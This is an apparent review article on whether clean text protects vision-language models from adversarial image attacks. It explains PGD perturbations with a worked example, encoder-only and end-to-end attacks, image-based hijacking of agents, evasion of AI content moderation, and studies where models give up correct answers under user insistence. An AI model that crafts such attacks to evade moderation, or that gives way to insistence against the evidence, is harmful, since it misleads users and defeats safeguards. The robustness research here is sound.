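# Whether Clean Text Protects Vision-Language Models from Attacks on the Image

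## Vision-language models, attacks on the image, and what the clean text contains

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and returns text, a label or a score for how well the two inputs match. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about documents, search picture libraries and screen uploads for banned content. Like other neural networks that process images, VLMs are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes the model's output wrong by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

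An image-only attack changes the image but not the text input. This unchanged text, called the clean text, may be a question, an instruction, a caption or background information. Intuitively, it should help, just as a reliable description helps a person interpret a blurred photograph. Whether a VLM gets the same benefit depends on how it combines its inputs, what the attacker targeted, and what the text contains.

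### Where the text meets the image

Most VLMs include a vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into lists of numbers called feature vectors. The designs differ in how they use these vectors.

CLIP processes image and text separately until the last step, when it compares them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in a shared space. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N wrong pairings. To classify a photograph, a user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep"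 for every candidate label and picks the label with the highest score. The text cannot alter the vector that the image encoder computes, so it cannot reverse a change that an attacker has made to that vector.

Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Align before Fuse*, added a stage that combines the image and text inputs. Their model, ALBEF, has a 12-layer image encoder, a 6-layer text encoder and a 6-layer fusion encoder that takes the output of both. Every layer of the fusion encoder adds image features to the word vectors through cross-attention, which gives each word its own weighting of the parts of the image. A small classifier at the end outputs the probability that the image and text match. ALBEF also computes a CLIP-style similarity before the fusion encoder, when the image and text have not yet been combined. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*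 (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) explains that image search with ALBEF uses the similarity to pick a shortlist and the match probability to rank it.

A model that writes free text needs a language model at its end. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects images to the language model in about the simplest way possible. A CLIP encoder with frozen weights turns the picture into a set of feature vectors Z, and a learned matrix W projects them into the space in which the language model represents words, H = W·Z. The language model then takes in the projected vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and combines image and text there.

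*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a narrower connection between the image encoder and the language model. It places a small network called the Q-Former after a frozen image encoder. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors of 768 numbers each, which extract information from an encoder output of, for instance, 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The language model receives less than a tenth of that volume, placed before the text prompt. In the basic version, the question and the image are first combined in the language model, as in LLaVA. When the team fine-tuned BLIP-2 for question answering, they also fed the question into the Q-Former, so that its words influence which visual features reach the language model. *InstructBLIP* (2023) extended this to instructions in general.

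In all of these models, the vision encoder processes only pixels. Clean text can change how later parts of the model use the image features, and with a question-aware Q-Former it can change which features are selected, but the attack has damaged the features before the text has any effect.

A vision encoder that feeds a language model is still the dominant approach, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which cites Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B. However, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward training vision and language together from the beginning, and *NeoMME* (2026) lists models, including Fuyu and one variant of Gemma 4, that feed patches of the raw image directly into the main network. Models of this second kind have no separate encoder for an attacker to target.

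### How an attacker computes the change

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack the standard benchmark for testing defenses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave the formulation below in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

The attacker starts with a model whose weights are θ, an image x and the correct answer y. A loss function L measures how badly the model's output fits y. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adding a perturbation δ to the image:

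maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel, and researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. PGD looks for a good δ by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a change of brightness would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step size α, however weak its influence. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 brightness values, and that many small changes in harmful directions can add up to a large effect on the output. The projection Π then sets any pixel that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value.

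In this example, a pixel has a brightness of 120, the budget is ε = 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. The pixel may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point inside the budget, so this pixel might start at 127.

- **Step 1.** The gradient at this pixel is positive. PGD adds 2 and reaches 129, which is 9 levels above the original. The projection sets the pixel back to 128.
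- **Step 2.** PGD computes the gradient afresh, because all the other pixels have moved too. This time it is negative at our pixel. PGD subtracts 2 and reaches 126, which is 6 levels above the original and within the budget, so the projection changes nothing.

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, used this budget and step size for 20 steps and described the result as almost imperceptible. They also tested a stronger setting, ε = 0.2 (51 brightness levels), where the noise is obvious. Zhang and colleagues allowed only 2/255. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong or the targeted output, means little unless the budget is also reported.

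The same method can force a particular output. The attacker replaces y with the desired answer and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that answer.

PGD finds a harmful image but does not prove that it is the most harmful one within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. However, they tested classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR10, two datasets of very small images, and a VLM is much larger and very different from those classifiers. Withstanding PGD is therefore evidence that a VLM is robust, but falls well short of a guarantee.

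### What the attacker knows and what the attack aims at

PGD needs gradients, which the attacker computes from the model's weights. An attack with full access to both is a white-box attack. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) argues that assuming this access can be too idealistic, since most developers do not release the details of their models. In a transfer attack, an outsider instead computes the image on an available model and uses it against one that is unavailable. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. The CIFAR10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues hardened was 64% accurate against transfer attacks and 46% accurate against white-box ones.

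Attackers also choose which part of the model to attack. An encoder-only attack distorts the output of the vision encoder, without regard to the text or the final answer. Cui and colleagues attacked LLaVA this way by pushing the CLIP features of a picture away from a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep", without running the language model. This takes much less compute than calculating gradients through the whole system, and it requires less access. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes an attacker who has only the vision encoder, and justifies this by citing the many competitive VLMs, such as Qwen-VL and Phi-Vision, that anyone can download. A product that combines a secret language model with a public encoder is vulnerable to the same method.

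An end-to-end attack optimizes the image through the whole model, based on the model's final output. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), the loss depends on the image, the question q and a target response Y. Because the loss includes the question, the optimization works against any help the question gives the model. The goal is a single image that produces the same response whatever the user asks.

The choice among these attacks matters a great deal when judging whether clean text protects a model. If a model given helpful text answers correctly despite an encoder-only attack, the text may have protected it. But it is also possible that the experimenter didn't try to overcome the text, and that an end-to-end attack with the same budget would have succeeded.

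The same caution applies to defenses, which should be tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. If an operator protects a model by adding a sentence to the prompt, an adaptive attacker includes that sentence when computing the gradients. Mądry and colleagues complained in 2017 that earlier defenses did not make clear what they guaranteed. Their remedy was to specify the allowed attacks first and then defend against all of them.

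### Three roles of clean text

Cui and colleagues illustrate their encoder-only attack with a photograph of two sheep. Suppose that three different texts accompany the attacked version of it.

The question "What animal is this?" states the task and limits the answer to animals. A language prior, the tendency of a model to prefer answers that fit the question's wording, may also make common animals more likely. But the question contains no evidence that the animal is a sheep rather than a dog, so if the attack has removed the sheep from the image features, the model cannot recover it from the text.

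A model can still answer correctly after an attack on the image if the question concerns something the attack did not target. Given the attacked sheep photograph, LLaVA answered questions about the sheep incorrectly and other questions correctly. It would be odd to credit the text with protecting the model here, because the attacker had damaged one part of the picture's content and the user asked about another. An attacker who wanted to make those answers wrong too would have chosen a different objective.

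If the sentence "This picture comes from a farm that keeps only sheep" comes before the question, the text supplies evidence about the answer, and a model could get it right without the image. LLaVA did recover in Cui and colleagues' experiment once they gave it additional context. This protection is real, but the text may be replacing the image, so experiments need text-only accuracy as a control, which is the accuracy the model reaches with the text and no usable image. The question itself can also contain evidence. Cui and colleagues give the example of a question about why a cow is lying down, where "resting" is a good guess even without the photograph.

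The third text is a caption, "Two sheep," with the instruction to judge whether it fits the picture. Like the farm sentence, it names the animal, but here the model has to check that claim. A model that accepted captions without checking would approve all of them, so the verdict has to come from comparing the caption with the image, which the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues show the consequence in ALBEF on visual entailment, a task in which the model decides whether a picture supports a statement. Changing only the image turned the verdict from "entailment" to "contradiction."

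The same words can therefore play different roles, depending on how they are used. "Two sheep" is evidence when it comes before a question about the animal, and a claim when the model is asked whether it is true. The model's design also limits which roles a text can play. CLIP scores a text against an image and has no separate input for background information, so its text is normally a candidate label or caption. LLaVA and BLIP-2 accept text in any of the three roles, or a mixture.

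### Who writes the prompt and who supplies the image

Image-only attacks matter in practice because in many deployments attackers cannot rewrite the prompt. The operator or the user writes the text, and the image comes from an outside source.

Content moderation is the clearest case. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) describes automated screening of user-generated content as widespread, and VLMs are taking over part of the work. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that apply a platform's policies and found that they outperformed the moderation systems now in use. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a LLaVA-type captioning model that already runs in a video platform's moderation system, where it cut the leakage of violating videos by a relative 42.7%. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times,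 reports that Meta wants its language models to take over more than 90% of the review of certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. Employees have called the transition a mess, while Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Uploaders of banned material have a strong incentive to alter images to avoid detection, and an average error rate gives little information about how well the systems handle such images.

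*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) studies a similar division in AI agents that act on what they find in images, where the user's instruction is trusted and the image from the environment is not. The attacker tries to make the agent carry out a different task, but cannot change the instruction, the system prompt or the chat history. *VisInject* (2026) also limits the attacker to changing pixels, and gives the example of an agent that reads screenshots of live web pages, where a manipulated banner could influence its next action. An attacker may also write misleading words into the image, which is called a typographic attack.

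The text that operators control in these settings mostly states the task. A moderation policy, for example, defines what counts as a weapon or nudity but contains no information about whether a given upload shows either. A post's caption might contain that information, but it is not clean text because the uploader wrote it.

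## Theory: how far clean text can offset a corrupted image

When clean text contains evidence about the answer, its influence depends on how the model combines it with the image. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) found that a simple sum predicts the result well. The idea comes from research on human perception, where similar sums describe how people combine sight with touch or hearing.

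### The additive rule

The team gave each model a question q, a text passage t and an image v, with the passage and the image supporting different answers. If the question was about the color of the sky, the passage might describe it as gray while the photograph showed it as blue. Call the text's answer a_T and the image's answer a_V. The team measured the model's preference between them as log-odds:

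s = log [ P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q) ]

At s = 0 the two answers are equally likely. At s = +3 the text's answer is about 20 times as likely as the image's, and at s = −3 it is the other way round.

Bayes' rule splits this score into two parts:

s = log [ P(t, v | a_T, q) / P(t, v | a_V, q) ] + log [ P(a_T | q) / P(a_V | q) ]

The second part, π_0, is the preference that the model has from the question alone, so this is where a language prior enters. The first part is the evidence from the passage and the image together. Barua and colleagues assumed that the model treats the two sources as independent once the answer is fixed, which turns the joint evidence into a sum, e_T + e_V. They then added a weight for each source, because a model may make too much or too little use of one of them:

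s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

The team measured e_T by asking the question with the passage but no image and subtracting π_0 from the resulting log-odds. They measured e_V the same way, with the image but no passage. Because both kinds of evidence are measured for each example, only the two weights have to be fitted, and these are constant for a given model and dataset.

### How well the rule predicts real models

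Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicting examples from three datasets of scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. They tested four open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They presented each example at every combination of six levels of image blur and six levels of word noise, which replaces part of the passage with random words.

The team fitted the weights on conditions where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new examples where both were degraded. The predictions had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.69 for Gemma3 and 0.80 to 0.86 for the other three models. Larger versions of three of the models, with up to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

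Other rules fit worse or about equally well. R² was 0.22 to 0.35 lower under a rule in which the model follows whichever source gives the more confident answer, and 0.14 to 0.32 lower when both weights were fixed at 1. Letting the strength of one source change the influence of the other raised R² by at most 0.001.

The team also tested the weights on new kinds of damage. They blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and rewrote the passages so that they stayed fluent but supported the answer less and less. The weights from the blur and word-noise experiment predicted these results almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² values within 0.021 of each other.

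On undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, as expected, since the passages state an answer outright while the model has to interpret the image. This difference could explain earlier reports that VLMs have a "blind faith in text". On the real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight than text (0.71 against 0.48), but the average evidence was 4.77 for the text's answer and only 1.65 for the image's. The rule therefore gives 0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10 ≈ +1.0, which favors the text's answer.

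The additive rule can also explain a result in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026). As the images were degraded, Qwen3's accuracy on images alone declined gradually, but when a conflicting text was present, the model switched abruptly from the image's answer to the text's. Suppose the image supplies 4 units of evidence and the text supplies 3 against it. If blur halves the image evidence to 2, the model still gives the image's answer when there is no text, but it gives the text's answer when the text is present.

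The rule is still an approximation. It predicts scores for two given answers. When the models reasoned freely before choosing between the two, their choices agreed with the sign of the measured log-odds in 75% to 82% of the consistent cases.

### From a blurred image to an attacked one

To apply the rule to attacks, we let positive numbers favor the correct answer rather than the text's answer. In this example, both weights are 1, π_0 is 0, the clean text contributes +3, and the original image contributes +2.

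| Situation | Text | Image | Total | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | +3 | +2 | +5 | 99% |
| Blur removes all image evidence | +3 | 0 | +3 | 95% |
| Attack reverses the image evidence | +3 | −6 | −3 | 5% |
| Attack, with only a bare question as text | 0 | −1 | −1 | 27% |

Blur destroys evidence, so at worst the image contributes nothing and the text decides the answer. An attacker can also make the image support a wrong answer. The text then protects the model only while its evidence for the correct answer outweighs the false evidence in the image. A bare question contains no evidence about the answer, so any image evidence against the correct answer is enough to cause an error. A language prior changes this somewhat, because the attacker needs more false evidence when the correct answer is common and less when it is unusual.

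How far the attacker has to push the image evidence also depends on the weights. With π_0 at 0, the image evidence has to fall below −(β_T/β_V)·e_T. For a text with e_T = +3, that threshold is about −2.0 with Qwen3.5-4B's weights on real-world scenes and about −4.3 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B's weights on everyday photographs, so the attacker would have to push the evidence more than twice as far below 0 in the second case.

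All of this is an inference because Barua and colleagues tested degraded images, not adversarial ones. The sum may not hold for an image that an attacker has optimized, since an end-to-end attack searches for inputs on which a model behaves unusually. Even without an attacker, the rule leaves 14% to 31% of the variation unexplained.

However, there is a formal reason to expect attacks to do much more damage than ordinary corruption. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) analyzes linear models that combine two sources, such as a camera and a laser scanner. An attacker who can change every input value of one source by up to ε can lower the score for the correct answer by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on that source. The effect of random noise depends instead on the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is far smaller than the sum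 of the absolute weights when there are many inputs.

In a simple linear example, an image has 150,000 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 in the log-odds. Random noise with a typical size of 8/255 shifts the total by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make every change push in the same direction, which shifts the total by 4.7. That would turn image evidence of +2 into −2.7. Clean text worth +3 would keep the combined total slightly positive, at +0.3, but not if the attacker had twice the budget. Vision encoders are not linear, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why a model's resistance to noise is a poor guide to its resistance to attacks.

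### Modality preference and vulnerability

Text can't compensate for a damaged image if the model doesn't use the text. Kim and Ghosh showed that this problem can go unnoticed after ordinary training. If two sources contain the same useful feature, a linear model can take it from either one or from both in any proportion, and its predictions on clean data will be equally good. Accuracy on clean data therefore doesn't show whether the model could rely on the second source if the first were corrupted.

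Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a guarantee for models that encode each source separately and add up the results in a final linear layer. For an image-only attack, with V for the image and T for the text, it is:

smallest successful change ≥ (c_V·ζ_V + c_T·ζ_T + b) / (c_V·τ_V)

The margin ζ measures how much more strongly a source supports the correct class than its closest rival. The factor c is the weight the final layer gives to that source, and b is a constant. The sensitivity τ_V is the most the image's margin can change per unit of change in the pixels. The size of a pixel change is its total (Euclidean) length, not the largest change to any one pixel.

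Clean text appears only in the numerator, so it increases the change that the attacker needs. With both weights at 1, an image margin of 2, a text margin of 3, b = 0 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the model is safe against any change smaller than (2 + 3)/0.5 = 10. Without the text, this limit is 2/0.5 = 4. If the model doubles its weight on the image, the limit with text falls to (4 + 3)/(2 × 0.5) = 7. A stronger preference for the image therefore reduces the protection that the text provides. The formula is a lower bound, so an attack larger than these values may still fail.

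The team tested the theory mainly on sound and video. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of clips of human actions, a model trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on sound. An attack on the audio cut its accuracy from 64.3% to 11.0%, while an attack of the same nominal size on the video cut it only to 61.6%. This fits the prediction that attacks do the most harm when they target the source a model relies on most.

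Attacks on the image can still succeed against a model that relies more on text. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) examined classifiers for hateful memes, which depend heavily on the meme's text. Attacking only the image could reduce their accuracy more than attacking only the text. This is consistent with the bound, in which vulnerability is the product of weight and sensitivity, c·τ. A model that gives the image little weight can still be vulnerable if small pixel changes alter the image features a lot. The study also found that how the classifiers combined image and text features made little difference to how often they failed.

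The guarantee also assumes that the image cannot affect the text's margin. That is true when two encoders work separately until the end, but not in LLaVA, where the language model processes image and words together. Yang, Wei and colleagues extended their analysis to such cases. For an image-only attack, the denominator becomes

c_V·τ_VV + c_T·τ_TV

where τ_VV is the image's effect on its own margin and τ_TV is its effect on the text's margin. An attacker can then win in two ways, by creating false image evidence or by weakening the contribution of the text, and not a word of the text has to change. Barua and colleagues found almost no such interaction when they combined blur with word noise, but neither kind of damage was designed to produce it.

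### Text-only accuracy as the control

A model with a perfect detector for attacked images that ignored every image the detector flagged would answer from the text alone, so its accuracy under attack would equal its text-only accuracy. Text-only accuracy is therefore a benchmark for judging protection. If a model's accuracy under attack is higher than this, the extra correct answers must come from image evidence that survived the attack. If it is lower, the model would do better without the attacked image.

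The Kinetics-Sounds results, where the attacked input is video or audio rather than an image, show both outcomes. Accuracy was 61.6% when the video was attacked and 48.0% when it was removed, so video evidence that survived the attack still added considerably to accuracy. Removing the audio left 23.0% accuracy, about twice as much as attacking it did.

Yang, Wei and colleagues also tested a model that combines images with text, on the food-classification dataset Food101. It scored 82.2% on clean inputs and 78.3% with the images missing, so the text was nearly sufficient. With attacked images it scored 72.8%. The clean text kept accuracy fairly high, but the model scored 5.5 points lower than it would have by ignoring the images.

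*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger gap. The study's model used the words, sound and video of each clip to judge whether a film reviewer was positive or negative. Attacking only the video reduced its accuracy from 79.8% to 51.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on only the words and sound reached 73.4%, so these two clean sources contained enough information for most of the answers, but the attacked video overrode them.

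The benchmark also limits what any defense can recover from the text. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measures an image's value as I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known, and proves that this equals the difference in training loss between the best possible model and the best model that ignores images. If a question has four equally likely answers and the image shows which is correct, the image adds 2 bits. If a background sentence has already ruled out two of the answers, the image adds only 1 bit. When an attack removes that bit, the model has to guess between the remaining two answers, however well it uses the text.

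Text-only accuracy varies widely between tests. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% for AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% for MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) were written so that their wording reveals little about the answer, and open models answered only about 1% to 9% of them without the image. Ahmed and colleagues found that the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. Accuracy of 50% under attack is therefore no evidence of robustness on MMMU, but it would indicate considerable robustness on a test where the text alone yields 5%.

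A model can have high text-only accuracy even when the text contains no evidence for the answer. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that about 78.6% of the correct answers in one set of driving questions were "Going Straight", so a model can score well on that set by always giving that answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) avoids this problem by using a balanced set of 300 yes/no questions. Without images, LLaVA answered "no" every time and scored 50%. With partly blacked-out images, it scored 88% at the milder setting and 78% at the harsher one, and the gain over 50% came from the parts of the image that remained.

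The drop in accuracy is a poor substitute for this control, because a model that barely uses images has little to lose. When *UMM-JEPA* (2026) removed half of the image patches, its model lost 7.3 points and the Qwen-VL model used for comparison lost only 2.3. The paper does not present this as a robustness result, because its model also appeared to rely more on what the images showed. *Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation* (2023) reports that attacks on a single input tend to fail because the other input corrects the error. It also reports that image attacks had no discernible effect when the generated ending had no meaningful connection to the picture, so some of these attacks may have failed because the model made little use of the image, rather than because the text corrected the error.

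Measuring text-only accuracy takes care because a VLM without an image may not perform as well as the language model inside it. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with its language model, Vicuna, on questions that need no image, and LLaVA did consistently worse on identical text. Testing a VLM without the image can therefore underestimate how much information the text contains. A separate model trained on text, like the two-source model in the film-review experiment, may be a fairer standard. Substituting a blank image can also skew the results. Ahmed and colleagues found that unmodified models gave unsupported answers to blank or mismatched images 45% to 88% of the time instead of pointing out the problem. Models that so often fail to flag an entirely black image are unlikely to discount one whose pixels have changed too little for a person to see.

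## Conflict tests: which source models follow when image and text disagree

Conflict tests pair an unaltered image with text that contradicts it and record which of the two the model's answer follows. They measure modality preference, the tendency to follow one source over the other. Even if a model follows text that plainly contradicts an unaltered image, the tests give several reasons to doubt that true text would keep it safe from a manipulated image.

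### False descriptions of honest images

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions. These included 1,000 each about everyday photographs, scanned documents and mathematical problems with figures. The other 2,500 asked which brand a web page belonged to, given a screenshot and the page's HTML.

The team gave GPT-4o the image, the question and the correct answer, and had it write two short descriptions, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Each description had to contain enough information to answer the question without the image. When GPT-4o answered the photograph questions from these descriptions alone, it scored 90.1% with the true ones and 17.6% with the false ones. A third condition used unrelated Wikipedia passages. In the web-page task, the false text imitated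 phishing sites that put another company's name into their HTML. The team also put a sentence before the text to warn the models that the text might contain errors.

To measure the bias, Deng and colleagues took the questions on which a model's image-only and text-only answers differed, and computed a text preference ratio:

TPR = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

Here p_txt is the share of these questions on which the model, given both sources, repeated its text-only answer, and p_img is the share on which it repeated its image-only answer. A model that always follows the text scores 100%. The ratio excludes answers that match neither source.

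| Model | Accuracy on photographs, no added text | Accuracy on photographs, false text | TPR on photographs, false text | TPR on web pages, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 7.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
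| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% | 23.5% |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 74.1% | 50.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 74.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 59.2% |

Seven of the ten models followed the false text more often than the photograph, but Claude Sonnet almost never followed the text and lost no accuracy. How often a model followed false text also depended on the task. Claude Haiku did so on 83% of the photograph conflicts but only 6% of the web-page ones, while GPT-4o's rate rose to 49% on the mathematical problems.

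Some models also failed to distinguish true text from false. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text about equally often in both cases (86.3% and 85.5%), and Qwen2-VL-7B followed it more often when it was false (29%) than when it was true (13%).

Replacing "Please focus on the text" with "Please focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference only slightly, from 16.8% to 14.2%. Using a larger language model reduced text preference more. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, it fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 67.6% at 34 billion. Phi3.5 also followed the text more when it came before the image.

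Fine-tuning had the largest effect. The team trained two models on 1,000 examples, split equally among text-only tasks, ordinary visual questions, and visual questions with true, false or irrelevant text. Accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8% to 82.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. However, both models' accuracy with true text fell by about 5 points. True text had raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 7.3 points over the image alone before fine-tuning, but raised it by only 2.8 points afterwards. This smaller benefit is worrying if clean text is meant to compensate for an attacked image, although the images in this experiment were intact.

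Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training on far more text than image-text data. In their analysis, learning from both kinds of data creates an error that falls mostly on the rarer kind. With nine text examples for every image-text example, the upper bound on the model's loss includes 90% of this error for image-text inputs and 10% for text inputs. Because these are only upper bounds and depend on the analysis's assumptions, they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

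### Persuasive false text

The false descriptions in that study were short and neutral, whereas *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasive messages. Its dataset, ConText-VQA, contains 920 multiple-choice questions that all 11 tested models answered correctly from the image. After giving its initial answer, each model received a message arguing for the wrong option that the models had found most plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages in four styles: insistent repetition, a seemingly logical argument, a claim of expertise and an emotional appeal. For a photograph in which the highest bird is flying, the logical version argued that the bird was perched, citing its still posture and the lack of motion blur.

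A single message reduced average accuracy from 100% to 51.7%. Accuracy was lowest after logical arguments (43.5%) and highest after emotional appeals (61.5%). GPT-4o mini fell to 16.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.6%. Further messages had less effect, and after four of them the two models' accuracy was 12.0% and 79.4%. A system prompt telling the model to examine the image carefully raised the accuracy of the four proprietary models by 4 to 9 points.

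Accuracy understates the effect, because a model's confidence can fall before its answer changes. Among the questions where InternVL3-8B kept its correct answer, the share answered with more than 99% confidence fell from 84.9% to 38.8% over four rounds. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may overstate how easily they are swayed when they can reason before answering.

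GPT-4o kept 80% to 87% accuracy against the argued messages but only 26.4% against plain repetition, which offers no evidence about the picture. This suggests that the model responds to something besides evidence. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suspect that heavy training to follow instructions makes proprietary models give in when a user insists. If so, part of the apparent preference for text is deference to a user who objects, and that deference would not help a user who simply asks a question about an attacked image.

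### Models that follow the image

Models do not always follow the text. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten omni-modal models, which process audio as well as images and text. Each of the 1,000 examples combined a picture of one subject, a sound from another and a short sentence about a third, such as "the bird is squawking". The three subjects were unrelated, and the model had to choose what the example was "mainly about".

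Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence in 7%. Two open models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the sentence slightly more than half the time, but without the sound, all ten favored the picture over the sentence.

Yan and colleagues contrast this with the text bias of earlier VLMs and attribute the change to newer designs that represent all inputs in one shared space. But the tasks also differed. A description written to answer a specific question is much stronger evidence than a one-line statement in a test that asks for the main subject. Running both tests on the same models would distinguish between the two explanations.

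Some older designs also favor the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions and asked four models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when asked about the caption, often naming the object in the picture instead. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are very small, Qwen2.5-VL answered with the caption's label when asked about the picture. All four models contain a language model trained on large amounts of text, so an excess of text in training cannot fully explain which modality a model favors.

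The source a model follows can change from one set of conflicts to another. In *Grounding on Request* (2026), two Qwen models favored the text on one set and the image on two others. Barua and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen3.5-4B, which leaned toward the text on real-world scenes but toward the image on scanned documents. The ratio of text evidence to image evidence was half as large for the documents as for the scenes.

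*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models' preferences between image and text shifted with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence, and that no single factor reliably predicted them. It concluded that modality preference is an artifact of the test setup, not a fixed property of a model. At a minimum, a text preference ratio from one benchmark should not be used as a safety rating for another task.

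### How a model settles the conflict

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, propose that a model's relative uncertainty about the image and the text largely determines which one it follows. They varied how hard each source was to interpret. A picture might show one clear red square, or a small, partly hidden one among many other shapes. The text might state outright that the square is blue, or say that it has the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings.

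The team measured uncertainty as entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. With H_t for the entropy given only the text and H_v for the entropy given only the image, the relative uncertainty is:

ΔH = 2(H_t − H_v) / (H_t + H_v)

If H_t is 0.2 and H_v is 0.6, ΔH is −1, so the model is more certain about the text. In all six models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which they followed each source half the time. The Qwen models' balance point was below zero, so the text had to be clearly easier than the image before they followed it as often as the image. The LLaVA models' balance point was near or above zero.

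Near the balance point, the models' leading answer changed more often between layers. The team read off the leading answer at each layer and counted how often it switched between the text's answer and the image's. LLaVA-1.6-7B averaged 1.43 switches on these close cases and 0.71 on clear ones.

Hua and colleagues looked for the components responsible. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal states, and found that both the image's label and the caption's label were easy to recover after the early layers. By the last layers, a probe could also determine almost perfectly whether the two matched. The models therefore had the information needed to detect the conflict, but often did not use it. Detecting a mismatch also cannot show which source is wrong.

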